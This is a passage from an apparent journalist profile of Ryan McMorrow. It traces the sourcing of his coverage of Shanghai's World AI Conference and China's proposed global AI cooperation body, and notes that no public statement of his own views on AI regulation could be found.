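McMorrow appears to have covered the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. His own articles are hard to trace, so these details come from other outlets. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on 26 July by proposing a world AI cooperation organisation. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents it as a way to make AI development more open, inclusive and equitable. Li also called AI governance fragmented and wanted countries to agree on a common framework, according to Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025).

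Free Malaysia Today's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) paraphrased Li as acknowledging that AI faced obstacles, including a limited supply of high-end chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent. The paraphrase doesn't mention a country, but US export controls were the obvious background.

The organisation launched in Shanghai a year later. State media described it as an intergovernmental body, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Xi attended the conference in person for the first time and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. Sheehan suspected that China would deliver less than it had under the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because the economy had slowed and government revenue was shrinking. Huawei planned to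 show the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a powerful AI computing system, at the conference.

Shanghai's city government leads the conference and the foreign ministry handles its international side, so the CAC was not the main force behind this diplomacy. The CAC has its own older event, the World Internet Conference, and Sheehan sees some bureaucratic competition between them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the cooperation body as an international version of the chatbot tests.

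McMorrow has no traceable byline on any AI story from 2026 or any story about DeepSeek, whose rise Olcott and Wu covered for the FT. The Irish Times' *The global AI race* reprints a longer FT analysis of DeepSeek, but its authorship is unconfirmed.

### His own opinions

Searches found no interview, podcast or public post in which McMorrow gives his own view of AI risk or of how governments should regulate AI, though he may have expressed one on social media or at an event. His FT profile, *Ryan McMorrow*, covers only his earlier work and his beat, which runs from early-stage start-ups to China's largest technology groups.

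The censorship story contains a few judgements in the reporters' own words. McMorrow and Hu wrote that China was putting in place the world's toughest regulatory regime for AI, without comparing it with any other country's, and that ByteDance's model "adeptly parrots" official talking points. But these lines come from a news story with two authors and describe how strict the system is and what it produces. They don't show what McMorrow thinks a government should do about AI or how dangerous he thinks it is.
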